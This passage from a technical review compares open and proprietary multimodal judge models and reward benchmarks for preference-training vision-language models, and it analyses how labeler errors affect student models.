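| 7B, LLaVA-Critic | 100.3 | 71.6 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
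| 72B, before DPO | 93.5 | 72.0 | 51.7 | 81.5 | 3.60 | 3.61 |
| 72B, LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 103.2 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 86.2 | 3.85 | 3.67 |
| 72B, LLaVA-Critic | 104.4 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 3.86 | 3.77 |

LLaVA-Critic was the best labeler on all six benchmarks at 72B and on five of the six at 7B. The exception was MMHal-Bench, where the reward model trained on human preferences did better. That fits the reward model's training, since the LLaVA-RLHF crowdworkers had chosen answers mainly by which hallucinated less. But these results don't isolate the effect of human versus AI labels, because LLaVA-Critic also learned from 9,400 of the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons, among much other data, and the two judges are different models.

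More surprisingly, LLaVA-OneVision 7B labeled its own answers without any training as a judge and still produced more than four fifths of LLaVA-Critic's gain on every benchmark except video captions. An earlier LLaVA-Critic, trained on 53,000 examples, was a slightly worse labeler than the untrained judge on LLaVA-in-the-Wild and LLaVA-Wilder.

In RLAIF-V, by contrast, LLaVA 1.5 became less accurate on AMBER after training on its own whole-answer labels. LLaVA-OneVision is a much stronger model, which probably explains part of the difference. The procedure also helps a weak judge, because 20 comparisons average out some of its errors and the best and worst of five answers are easier to tell apart than two random ones. The tests also differ, since four of the six benchmarks here reward good conversation. An open model with no training as a judge can evidently give useful labels for conversation,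 even if it is unreliable on any single pair.

LLaVA-Critic did not include a control with random labels, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on the judgements. It also did not test a 72B labeler without critic training, so the value of that training at 72B is unknown.

The choice of benchmarks also favors LLaVA-Critic. Its training used the grading instructions of LLaVA-in-the-Wild, LLaVA-Wilder, WildVision-Bench and MMHal-Bench, which all use a GPT model as the grader. The team kept the benchmarks' questions out of the training data, but the judge had still learned which kinds of answers the grader scores highly and passed this on to the students. Human grading of the students' answers would have been more convincing.

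### Whole answers against single claims

Xiong's team also trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on LLaVA-Critic's labels and compared the result with RLAIF-V 7B, which started from the same model.

| Model | MMHal-Bench | WildVision-Bench | MME perception | MME cognition | MM-Vet | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 1.94 | 20.4 | 1510.7 | 348.2 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| with RLAIF-V's labels | 3.04 | 19.2 | 1362.7 | 302.9 | 26.7 | 35.4 |
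| with LLaVA-Critic's labels | 2.07 | 29.2 | 1500.4 | 350.7 | 32.2 | 34.2 |

RLAIF-V was far better on MMHal-Bench, the only hallucination test in the comparison, but its scores fell on MME and MM-Vet. LLaVA-Critic greatly improved conversation but barely changed general ability or hallucination. The two student models also trained on different questions, 33,800 for RLAIF-V and 9,400 for LLaVA-Critic, so the judging method alone can't explain the differences in their results. Still, the results match what each labeler had to decide. RLAIF-V's labeler looked only for false claims, whereas LLaVA-Critic judged the overall quality of an answer.

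### Independence or delayed dependence

Once trained, LLaVA-Critic runs on a team's own machines, which gives the team the same control as RLAIF-V's open labeler does. It can also choose among a model's answers at inference time. When it picked the best of five answers from the trained 7B student, the score on LLaVA-Wilder rose from 71.6 to 74.8.

Saving money is a weaker argument for the open judge. Xiong and colleagues estimate that three rounds of labeling with GPT-4o would have cost about $690. They call LLaVA-Critic "cost-free", which ignores the computing time and the GPT-4o calls that went into its training data. The saving becomes substantial only when many projects share the judge.

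The judge's standards remain those of GPT-4o and GPT-4V in 2024. If a student makes errors that these models couldn't detect, the judge has no obvious way to learn to detect them without new labels from people or a stronger model. LLaVA-Critic is independent in daily use, but "delayed dependence" better describes how it was made. It may also have inherited its teachers' biases. Other methods train a judge without any annotator.

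One LLaVA-Critic ablation suggests that a judge can learn to choose the better of two answers without GPT-4o's verdicts. A 7B judge trained only on single-answer scores, all from GPT-4o, picked the human-preferred answer in 66.4% of MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs. A judge trained only on pairs, where GPT-4V or people had chosen the better answer, did so in 65.9%. Training on the full dataset raised the figure from 55.0% to 68.9%. Because GPT-4V had labeled most of the pairs and GPT-4o had explained them all, the ablation doesn't show that human labels alone would have been enough.

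### How to measure a judge

A benchmark for judges contains pairs of answers in which the better one is already known. A judge's score is how often it picks the better answer, and random guessing would score 50% on average.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, collected 1,250 such pairs: 183 from general questions, 749 about hallucination and 318 about reasoning. With $G$, $H$ and $R$ as a judge's accuracy in these three categories, the benchmark has two averages:

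$$\text{overall}=\frac{183G+749H+318R}{1250},\qquad \text{mean of categories}=\frac{G+H+R}{3}.$$

Hallucination questions make up 60% of the overall score and a third of the mean across categories. GPT-4o scores 65.8 overall but has a category mean of 62.4, because it does worst on the general questions, which have little weight in the overall score.

Papers quote both the overall average and the mean of categories on VL-RewardBench, and the choice can change a ranking. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) presents an open 7B judge that scores 65.8 overall and 70.0 as the mean of categories. It matches GPT-4o and is behind Gemini 1.5 Pro (67.2) on the overall average, but beats both by more than seven points on the mean of categories. Li and colleagues themselves recommend the latter.

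The benchmark is deliberately hard for small open models. To find difficult pairs in the general and hallucination categories, the team had four such models, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge a large pool and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. People then checked the labels. Qwen2-VL 7B was one of the four, which explains why it scores 19.1% on hallucination, far below chance. That score understates how well it judges in general. On unfiltered, randomly chosen pairs, Gemini models scored above 95%.

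VL-RewardBench probably exaggerates the gap between proprietary and small open judges, because no proprietary model was used in the filtering. The reasoning pairs didn't go through that filter, and on those LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored 57.1% against GPT-4o's 70.5%, a much smaller gap than on hallucination (20.1% against 67.6%). Even this comparison may favour GPT-4o, which drafted the reasoning labels before people checked them.

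*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is broader, with 5,211 pairs covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. Three annotators judged each general pair, and subject experts checked the reasoning in answers to exam and mathematics questions. Both answers to each of those questions came from the same model, so the judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models. The best judges at its release, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% accuracy.

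MMRB2, the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, also covers images that models generate or edit. Much of it therefore tests a different task from judging written answers, and its scores can't be compared with those of the first version. *Omni-Reward* (2025) points out that existing benchmarks lacked a unified way to test whether a judge follows a particular written criterion, such as preferring the shorter of two correct answers.

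### Later open judges and the gap in 2026

Open judges have improved quickly on both benchmarks, though few of them are free of proprietary labels.

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model from Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 2.8 million preference pairs from seven datasets. About 2 million pairs came from MMPR and 83,000 from RLAIF-V, which an open model labeled. Another 200,000 came from a collection that combines GPT-4V's ratings from VLFeedback with human labels from RLHF-V and MM-RLHF. The rest were text-only pairs.

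*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VL-MDR, a reward model that also starts from Qwen2.5-VL 7B. For each question, VL-MDR picks the three most relevant of 21 criteria, such as object location or counting, scores the answer on each, and takes a weighted average. The team began with 414,000 pairs from seven datasets. Models had labelled VLFeedback, SPA-VL and RLAIF-V, and mainly people had labelled the other four. Three large open VLMs then judged every pair, and the team kept the 78% on which all three agreed with the original label. It dropped the rest instead of relabelling them, even if the original label came from GPT-4V.

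The table also includes R1-Reward, an open judge that writes out its reasoning before it decides.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, mean of categories | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 65.8 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (proprietary) | 67.2 | 62.5 | 71.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (proprietary) | 66.3 | 66.5 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B (open, no judge training) | 39.5 | 43.0 | 70.9 |
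| InternVL3 78B (open, no judge training) | 58.0 | 62.2 | not reported |
| R1-Reward 7B (open) | 71.9 | 71.4 | 82.2 |
| VL-MDR 7B (open) | 73.1 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| BaseReward 7B (open) | 82.2 | 80.9 | 72.8 |

Some figures in the overall column don't match the category scores. BaseReward's category scores are 68.6, 92.2 and 81.8, which give 86.1 when weighted by category size, but its published overall score is 82.2. The overall scores for R1-Reward and Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't match their category scores either. Both papers list LLaVA-Critic's mean of categories as 44.0, although the category scores beside it average 50.7. For the judges in the table, the means do match the category scores, so they are a safer basis for comparison than the overall scores.

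By that measure, BaseReward leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 14 points on VL-RewardBench, but by only 0.9 on Multimodal RewardBench. The most likely reason is that BaseReward trained on VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, the datasets from which VL-RewardBench took many of its pairs. It may have seen some of the test pairs, and it certainly learned from very similar ones. A version trained on RLAIF-V alone scored 92.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination category but 65.3% on Multimodal RewardBench. VL-MDR has the same advantage on VL-RewardBench, and it scores slightly below all three proprietary judges on Multimodal RewardBench.

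A weakness of Multimodal RewardBench is that much of it seems to test general judgement, safety and mathematics more than careful inspection of images. In one BaseReward experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a VLM as a judge using only text preferences from the Olmo-2 dataset, and it scored 71.4% on the benchmark, slightly above GPT-4o. The benchmark's emphasis may also explain why Qwen2-VL 72B matches GPT-4o on it but trails by 19 points on VL-RewardBench.

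Specialized open judges with 7 billion parameters now match or beat the proprietary models of 2024 and early 2025 on published benchmarks. R1-Reward beats them by ten points on the benchmark less affected by overlap. These scores don't show how open judges compare with the proprietary models of 2026. VL-MDR's results date from April 2026, but the newest proprietary judge they include is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Proprietary models have advanced a good deal since then and may well be ahead again.

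### Whether a better judge makes a better student

The size of the gap matters for preference training only if it affects the student model. In the VL-MDR experiments, Chen and colleagues tested this unusually directly by using several open judges to label answers for the same student, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, with the same questions and training settings.

| Labeler | Labeler's VL-RewardBench mean | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision-Bench | LLaVA-Wilder | MMHal-Bench |
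|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 90.3 | 54.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 51.0 | 101.4 | 67.1 | 76.2 | 4.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 66.6 | 101.4 | 67.8 | 75.0 | 4.0 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 68.8 | 101.9 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 4.2 |
| VL-MDR | 71.8 | 101.9 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 4.2 |

MM-RLHF-Reward is barely better than chance on VL-RewardBench, but its student gained at least 83% as much as VL-MDR's student on every test. LLaVA-Critic's student scored lower on LLaVA-Wilder, at 71.6, but the numbers in that row are copied from Xiong's paper and may reflect a different training setup.

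VL-RewardBench consists of pairs chosen for their difficulty, whereas a training pair usually consists of a model's best and worst answers. A judge can therefore fail on VL-RewardBench and still label training pairs well. The four tests may also be too coarse to separate good labels from mediocre ones.

Judging ability matters far more when the task is to pick a correct answer to a hard question. In the VL-RewardBench experiments, LLaVA-OneVision 7B answered 35.7% of MMMU-Pro's college-level exam questions correctly. When GPT-4o chose among eight of its answers, the score rose to 52.5%. Across six judges, the gain from this selection correlated with VL-RewardBench scores at above 0.9 for two different models. GPT-4o can often solve such a question itself and then look for the matching answer, but a judge can't be relied on to do this once the student model is stronger than it is.

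## Judges trained on deliberately corrupted answers

LLaVA-Critic learned to judge from verdicts given by people and proprietary models. A team can also make training pairs for a judge without collecting verdicts, by changing one detail in a copy of an answer. For example, "A red bicycle leans against a wall" becomes "A green bicycle leans against a wall". The original is the better answer by construction, so nobody has to check the photograph.

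POVID used pairs like this to train a student directly. Training a judge on them is more ambitious, because the judge must then compare ordinary answers, whose errors nobody planted. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) tried this with text-only models. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a language model writes a good answer and a deliberately worse one, explains which is better, and trains on its explanations over several rounds. The survey warns that repeated rounds could amplify the model's initial biases.

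### When the original is wrong too

The original answer doesn't have to be right for this to work. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, analyze a simplified case in which a fraction $\eta$ of the originals are right about some detail and the edit always turns right into wrong and wrong into right. Training always treats the original as better, so the label is correct with probability $\eta$. If $\Delta$ is the judge's score for the right version minus its score for the wrong one, the average loss and its minimum are

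$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta)=-\eta\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-\eta)\log\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad \Delta^*=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

If 80% of the original answers are correct, the margin $\Delta^*$ is $\log 4\approx 1.39$, and the judge learns to rank the correct version higher even though a fifth of its labels were wrong. At 60%, the margin falls to 0.41 but still favors the correct version.

If a model gets a certain kind of detail right less than 50% of the time, and edits happen to correct it, the judge learns to prefer the error. A high average accuracy doesn't prevent this, since the judge can learn a different margin for each kind of detail. Real edits are less harmful than the simplified ones, because changing a wrong color usually produces another wrong color, and such a pair teaches the judge little about the truth.

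### A judge that writes its own errors

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), Lin, Hu and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington used one open VLM, Llama-3.2-11B, to write answers, corrupt them and judge them. They took 100,000 image questions from LLaVA-OneVision's training data and treated two kinds of question differently.

For open questions, such as requests for a description, the model writes two answers. It keeps one and is told to rewrite the other with one or two false details, preserving the length, structure and style. Some versions of the instructions specify a change near the beginning, middle or end, presumably so that the judge doesn't learn to check only one place.

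Llama sometimes changed so much that a judge needs little skill to rank the pair. In one published example, the kept answer describes a downtown area with skyscrapers of 40 to 50 stories and glass facades in the afternoon sun, while the corrupted answer describes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 stories and brick facades in the moonlight.

The label is also less certain than in the bicycle example, because the corrupted answer starts from a different draft. If the kept answer has three errors and the other draft has none, adding two errors to the other draft still leaves it better than the kept answer.

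Planting a false detail doesn't work for closed questions, such as multiple-choice or counting problems, where a changed final answer may be obviously wrong. For these, Llama answers each question 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common answer becomes the preferred one and a randomly chosen different answer becomes the rejected one. Lin and colleagues call this majority voting, although the preferred answer may have less than half the votes.

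The current judge then compares each pair of answers in both orders and writes out its reasoning. The team keeps a pair only if the judge picks the supposedly better answer both times, then fine-tunes the judge on its reasoning and verdicts for those pairs. The improved judge repeats the process with new pairs.

The share of data that passed rose from 19% with the untrained Llama judge to 43% by the fourth round. If a judge chose at random in each order, 25% of the data would pass. The untrained judge's lower rate suggests a strong position bias, since no data passes when a judge always picks the first answer.

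### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose the question is how many bicycles are in a photo, and Llama answers "three" eight times, "two" five times and "four" three times. If there are two bicycles, every pair from this question marks the most common answer, "three", as preferred even though it is wrong. Pairing "three" with "four" gives the judge no information about the correct count, and pairing it with "two" trains the judge to reject the correct answer.

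The both-orders filter can remove wrongly labeled pairs only if the judge disagrees with their labels. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the labels are correct, and the judge passes 60% of the correctly labeled pairs but 20% of the wrongly labeled ones. The remaining pairs are then 92% correct (0.48 out of 0.52). But if the judge shares the model's mistakes and also passes 60% of the wrongly labeled pairs, the remaining pairs are still only 80% correct. The first judge is the same model that gave the most common answer, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes when judging. Training on the remaining pairs would then reinforce those mistakes.

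To test the majority labels, Lin and colleagues built another set of pairs using the correct answers supplied with the datasets. Surprisingly, the judges trained on majority labels did better than those trained on the correct answers, by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs and 9.5% on Multimodal RewardBench's short visual questions.

Much of the majority set's advantage came from its size. More of its pairs passed the filter, and its lead shrank when the team cut both sets to the same number of pairs. Fewer correct-answer pairs probably passed because that set includes questions that Llama usually gets wrong, and a judge with the same weakness would reject many of those pairs.

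The team suspects that flawed reasoning explains the rest. In one example from the correct-answer set, the judge chose the right transcription of a number, but its explanation praised the answer for describing the font and color and missed an extra digit in the other answer. Fine-tuning on that explanation teaches the judge to value detail over accuracy. The same thing could happen with majority labels, because that filter also checks only the verdict. The comparison shows that the method can work without answer keys on these two tests, but wrong majority labels could still do harm, and the team doesn't report how many were wrong.

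### What four rounds achieved

The table gives accuracy in percent. The VL-RewardBench column is the mean of its three categories, which follow it.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Multimodal RewardBench | Its safety category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, untrained | 38.3 | 29.7 | 30.4 | 54.9 | 49.9 | 31.7 |
| after round 1 | 45.2 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 59.6 | 51.9 | 28.9 |
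| after round 2 | 52.1 | 45.3 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 52.1 | 30.4 |
| after round 3 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 61.2 | 53.8 | 30.7 |
| after round 4 | 53.8 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 59.6 | 53.9 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 53.9 | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 51.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6 | 43.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 72.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

On VL-RewardBench, an 11B model caught up with a 90B model from the same family and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only data it had produced itself. It scored 8.6 points below GPT-4o overall and led only on general instructions, by 1.2 points, or about two pairs out of 183. The paper's abstract gives the final score as 51%, but the category scores average 53.8%, or 53.3% when weighted by category size.

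The gain may also overstate how much the judge improved. The untrained Llama scored well below chance because VL-RewardBench selects pairs that fool small models, so a judge can improve a lot just by losing the habits that make it choose wrongly on those pairs. The starting score is also uncertain. Lei Li and colleagues, who built VL-RewardBench, measured 42.8% for the same untrained model by taking the majority of five verdicts, which would reduce the gain from 15.5 points to 11.

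Multimodal RewardBench's pairs weren't selected that way, and the judge gained only four points on it. Most of the gain came from short visual questions, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 68.9%. Accuracy on general questions stayed at 59% overall, but the judge got better at identifying correct answers to VisitBench's varied instructions (54% to 64%) and worse at identifying correct captions in NoCaps (58% to 52%). Lin and colleagues suggest that the NoCaps photographs contain a wider range of objects than their training images. The NoCaps result is still disappointing because the method trains the judge on captions with planted errors.

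The safety score barely rose, from 31.7% to 32.9%. The team had never asked Llama to write harmful or biased answers, so the judge had no examples of them to learn from.

The judge's explanations did improve. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the team preferred the reasoning from later rounds in 11 cases and from early rounds in two. In one pair of answers, the first described a double-decker bus as blue and the second described it as red. After the first round, the judge called both descriptions accurate and chose the second answer for being more detailed and engaging. After the third round, it chose the same answer for correctly describing the bus as red.

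The whole process took about 400 H100 hours. Lin and colleagues evaluated their judge only on benchmarks and didn't train a student on its labels.

### A linear score on a frozen model

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, led by Yueying Li (not the Lei Li behind VLFeedback and VL-RewardBench), uses a much smaller judge. The same group had earlier tried a text-only version in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). They cut passages of web text in two and trained a reward model to prefer each passage's true continuation to those of other passages, often from the same text. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text, with no human labels, raised accuracy on a text reward benchmark by up to 7.7 points.

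For images, Li and colleagues start from Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, and leave all of its weights unchanged. When the model reads an answer, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers for each token. The method averages the vectors from one intermediate layer and multiplies the average by a set of learned weights:

$$s(x,y)=w^\top\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}h_t^{(L-k)}.$$

Here $x$ is the image and question, $y$ is an answer of $|y|$ tokens, and $h_t^{(L-k)}$ is the vector for token $t$ at $k$ layers below the top of an $L$-layer model. Only $w$ is trained. For the 2B model, it has 2,048 entries, and training it takes about a thousandth of the compute of full fine-tuning.

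The training data starts from PixMo, a public collection of human-written captions. A script edits the captions without using a model, for example changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". About two thirds of the edits swap words for colors, numbers, sizes or positions. The rest attach the end of another caption, shuffle and drop sentences, or substitute the caption of a different image. One processor core can make 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

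Training raises the original's score relative to the copy's. Suppose the averaged vectors have only two entries, (0.6, 0.2) for the true horse caption and (0.1, 0.3) for the copy. With $w=(1,2)$, the scores are 1.0 and 0.7. A training step adds a multiple of the difference between the vectors, (0.5, −0.1), to $w$. If the multiple is 1, $w$ becomes (1.5, 1.9), the scores become 1.28 and 0.72, and the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.56. The scorer thus learns whatever distinguishes originals from copies in Qwen3-VL's vectors, whether or not it relates to truth.

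In one control, every rejected caption came from a different image. The scorer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse than the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench. In a second control, people wrote the preferred captions and Qwen3-VL wrote the rejected ones, and the scorer learned to recognize human authors. Its accuracy on the benchmark was 36%, well below chance, and when it chose among Qwen3-VL's captions, the ones it picked contained hallucinations more often than randomly chosen ones. A similar problem appeared in the RLAIF-V experiments when human-corrected answers replaced the student's own preferred ones.

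The method still uses some human labels. People wrote the captions, and Li and colleagues chose the layer using the labels of Multimodal RewardBench, so they don't count that benchmark as an independent test. The best layer was four below the top in the 2B model and 12 below in the 32B model. In the 4B model, using the best layer instead of the last raised the score by 5.8 points across the five benchmark categories they used for comparison.

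### The lead over GPT-4o

With the 32B model, the scorer reached 72.4% overall on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o. Its lead is only 2.5 points when scores are averaged across categories.

| Judge | Overall | Mean of categories | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear score, Qwen3-VL 2B | 66.9 | 59.2 | 42.5 | 76.2 | 58.7 |
| linear score, Qwen3-VL 32B | 72.4 | 64.9 | 47.5 | 81.0 | 66.3 |
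| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 62.4 | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |

The lead comes entirely from the hallucination category, and GPT-4o is ahead in the other two. The hallucination category also suits this method unusually well because some of its pairs come from POVID, whose rejected answers also contain planted errors.

The 32B scorer and GPT-4o performed about the same on Multimodal RewardBench and on MMRB2, where they scored 59.9% and 59.7%. The unmodified Qwen3-VL 32B scored 64.6% on MMRB2 when the team prompted it to judge the pairs in words. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a scorer that uses a newer model's features can beat it even if that newer model could judge better in another way. The scorer's advantage over a written verdict is speed, since it processes each answer once and generates no text.

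### Edited captions against RLAIF-V's pairs

Li and colleagues also trained scorers on 15,000 of RLAIF-V's pairs, for which an open labeler had counted false claims in a model's own answers. Yu's team had made these pairs to train a student model, so this experiment tests how well they train a judge. The table gives the 2B model's accuracy in percent. The first column covers the same five categories of Multimodal RewardBench as before, and the last excludes VL-RewardBench pairs that also appear in RLAIF-V.

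| Training pairs | Weights trained | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| captions with one word changed | linear score only | 57.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| captions with mixed edits | linear score only | 58.4 | 67.9 | not reported |
| RLAIF-V | linear score only | 54.4 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | whole language model | 61.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

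With the model frozen, training on the edited captions beat training on RLAIF-V's pairs by roughly 3 to 5 points according to the abstract, though one difference in the table is only 1.9 points. Fine-tuning the language model on the same RLAIF-V pairs put RLAIF-V ahead on Multimodal RewardBench and nearly level on the VL-RewardBench pairs without overlap.

RLAIF-V's pairs therefore contain useful information that a linear score can't easily extract. The frozen scorer trained on RLAIF-V picked the preferred answer in only 55% of held-out RLAIF-V pairs, compared with 82% to 92% for the scorers trained and tested on edited captions. Two natural answers from one model differ in many ways, whereas an edited caption differs from the original only in the changed word. The captions were also more than twice as long as RLAIF-V's answers, so the same number of pairs gave the caption scorers more training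 text.

### Two scorers with similar benchmark scores

What the scorer learns depends on which edits it sees. If training includes a fixed penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the best weights satisfy

$$w^*=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\,{w^*}^\top d)\,d\big],$$

where $d$ is the averaged vector of a preferred caption minus that of a rejected one, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\,{w^*}^\top d)$ is large for pairs that the scorer still ranks wrongly. So $w^*$ is an average of the differences between preferred and rejected captions, with the hardest pairs counting most, and a different mix of edits gives a different average. The optimizer the team used doesn't solve exactly this problem, so they tested the prediction by experiment.

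CLIP measured how much each edit lowered the caption's match with the image. One 2B scorer trained on the quarter of edited pairs with the largest drops, and another on a quarter with almost no drop. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the first scored 60.3% and the second 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the first scored 78.4% and the second 72.0%. The second did better on reasoning pairs, scoring 63.4% to the first's 56.8%.

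A benchmark average can thus hide a large difference in what two judges are good at. The split doesn't cleanly separate obvious errors from subtle ones, though, because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, and in 43% of all pairs the edit came after that point. The second scorer may have differed mainly because it trained on errors late in long captions.

The edits also introduced a hidden difference in length, making captions about 5% shorter on average. Trained with the same recipe, the 2B scorer learned to favor short answers and the 8B scorer long ones. In Multimodal RewardBench's safety category, where length happens to predict the label, the 2B scorer got 99.8% and the 8B scorer 18.7%. Neither result measures safety, so Li and colleagues left the category out of their comparisons.

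### Benchmark rank and best-of-N selection

Li and colleagues tested the scorers in best-of-N selection by drawing 16 answers per prompt from Qwen3-VL 2B and 8B and using the scorers to select among them. The scorers' benchmark ranks didn't predict how much the scorers helped.

The 8B scorer failed most clearly on captions. Its choices mentioned an absent object in 37.6% to 41.4% of cases, depending on the model and prompts. Greedy decoding, where the model writes the most probable token at each step, did better in all four settings, with rates of 34.6% to 40.2%. The candidates included good captions, since choosing among them with COCO's object labels lowered the rate to between 5.6% and 9.4%.

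To find out why, the team placed corrupted copies among the 16 captions. Every scorer ranked the original above its corrupted copy at least 93% of the time. But the gap between the two scores was often smaller than the spread across the 16 captions, so the scores couldn't identify the most truthful of several different captions. The scorers had learned from their training data to compare a caption with its corrupted copy, but they couldn't extend this to comparing different captions, as best-of-N requires.

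On exam and mathematics questions, taking the model's most common answer beat using the scorers by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The scorers helped on a set of 500 hard questions about photographs, where the 8B model often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Its most common answer was right 66.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the 2B scorer's choice and 74.0% for the 8B scorer's, although the 8B scorer ranked higher on VL-RewardBench. An untrained Qwen3-VL 2B reached 76.0% by picking the answer to which it assigned the highest probability, so training added little.

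These results seem to contradict the high correlation that Lei Li and colleagues found between VL-RewardBench accuracy and best-of-N gains on exam questions. But their six judges were general-purpose VLMs, and a stronger VLM is likely to be better at both judging and solving such questions. Among scorers built the same way, a difference of a few benchmark points is evidently a much weaker predictor of best-of-N gains.

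The earlier text experiments were more successful, with Fan and colleagues' reward models improving best-of-N selection on mathematics. They also found a milder version of the same gap between benchmark and best-of-N results. Leaving out a penalty on extreme scores raised the peak gain on the benchmark's mathematics questions from 16.4 to 16.9 points, but roughly halved the benefit in best-of-N. With many candidates, the reward model without the penalty did worse than choosing at random. The team attributes this to best-of-N always picking the highest-scoring answer, which lets a single inflated score spoil the selection.

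### Training the scorer on verified errors

If planted errors differ too much from a model's own, the obvious remedy is to train on the model's own errors. Li and colleagues automatically sorted the sets of 16 answers into right and wrong, using COCO's object labels for captions and answer keys for exam and mathematics questions. This produced 3,462 pairs, 70% of them from questions with an answer key. The method needs no judge, but it works only on images for which people have prepared reference data.

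Captions chosen by the retrained 2B scorer mentioned an absent object 5.1 points less often than the models' most probable captions did. On caption prompts it hadn't trained on, the reduction was 4.1 points. The scorer was the best at avoiding hallucinations when choosing captions, but the worst at judging them on VL-RewardBench. Its accuracy on hallucination pairs was 68.8%, compared with 76.9% for the scorer it replaced, and its overall accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 67.9%.

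According to the abstract, the retrained scorer did worse on every reward benchmark, but the paper's results are more mixed. On MMRB2's reasoning pairs, accuracy rose slightly, from 53.3% to 53.9%. In a 4B version that continued from the earlier scorer instead of starting afresh, VL-RewardBench accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.0%, so a scorer can get better at selecting answers without becoming a worse judge.

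Li and colleagues used COCO's labels both to train the scorer and to measure its success, so the result shows only that the chosen captions mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the image. The captions may also have mentioned fewer of the objects that were present, as RLAIF-V 7B's descriptions did. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown the captions stayed informative.

The model that wrote the captions stayed the same in all of these tests. The team also ran one round of DPO on Qwen3-VL 2B to see whether a scorer's labels would improve a student. As a control, they included pairs with random labels, which the VLFeedback and LLaVA-Critic experiments did not have.

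| Labels for DPO | Captions with an absent object (%) | False object mentions (%) | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 |
| 8B scorer trained on edited captions | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 |
| automatic checks | 41.4 | 7.3 | 242 |
| random | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 |

Random labels lowered the first rate about as much as verified ones did. That drop of 3.4 points is 17 of the 500 captions and could be chance. The scorer's labels gave the lowest rate, but they also made the captions 7% shorter, and the verified labels did better on the share of false mentions. The training was brief, and a length limit excluded 19% to 27% of the pairs, so a longer run might have separated the labels more clearly. In this run, Li and colleagues could not show that choosing the pairs with a scorer made the student better than choosing them at random.

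## Labeler errors and how they reach the student

In Li and colleagues' short DPO run, randomly labeled pairs did no visible harm, perhaps because they pushed the student in no consistent direction. A real labeler's mistakes usually follow a pattern, and a student can learn a pattern. They can affect the student in three ways:

- The labeler can't see an error. If it can't read a shop sign, it accepts right and wrong readings of the sign equally often, and the student goes on misreading signs.
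- The labeler prefers the error. GPT-4V did this in VLFeedback when it gave full marks to an answer that denied there was a clock on the wall. Such labels train the student to make the mistake.
- The labeler prefers something unrelated to accuracy, such as long answers or its own phrasing. The student picks up the habit whether or not its answers become more accurate.

### Random and systematic errors

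Suppose a labeler flips 20% of its labels at random. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight, so out of 100 pairs, 80 push the student the right way and 20 push it the wrong way. That leaves a net push of 60. In general, a random error rate of $\varepsilon$ leaves a fraction

$$(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon=1-2\varepsilon$$

of the average signal. In the bicycle example, the average gradient for the score of "nobody" would shrink from −0.05 to −0.03. It would still point the right way, so the student would still learn to leave the man out, only more slowly. About 2.8 times as many pairs ($1/0.6^2$) would make the signal as strong as before relative to the other noise in training.

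Suppose that judging a tenth of the pairs correctly requires reading text in the image. The table compares the labeler that flips labels at random with two labelers that make errors only on these pairs. The signal ranges from 1, when every label is correct, to −1, when every label is wrong.

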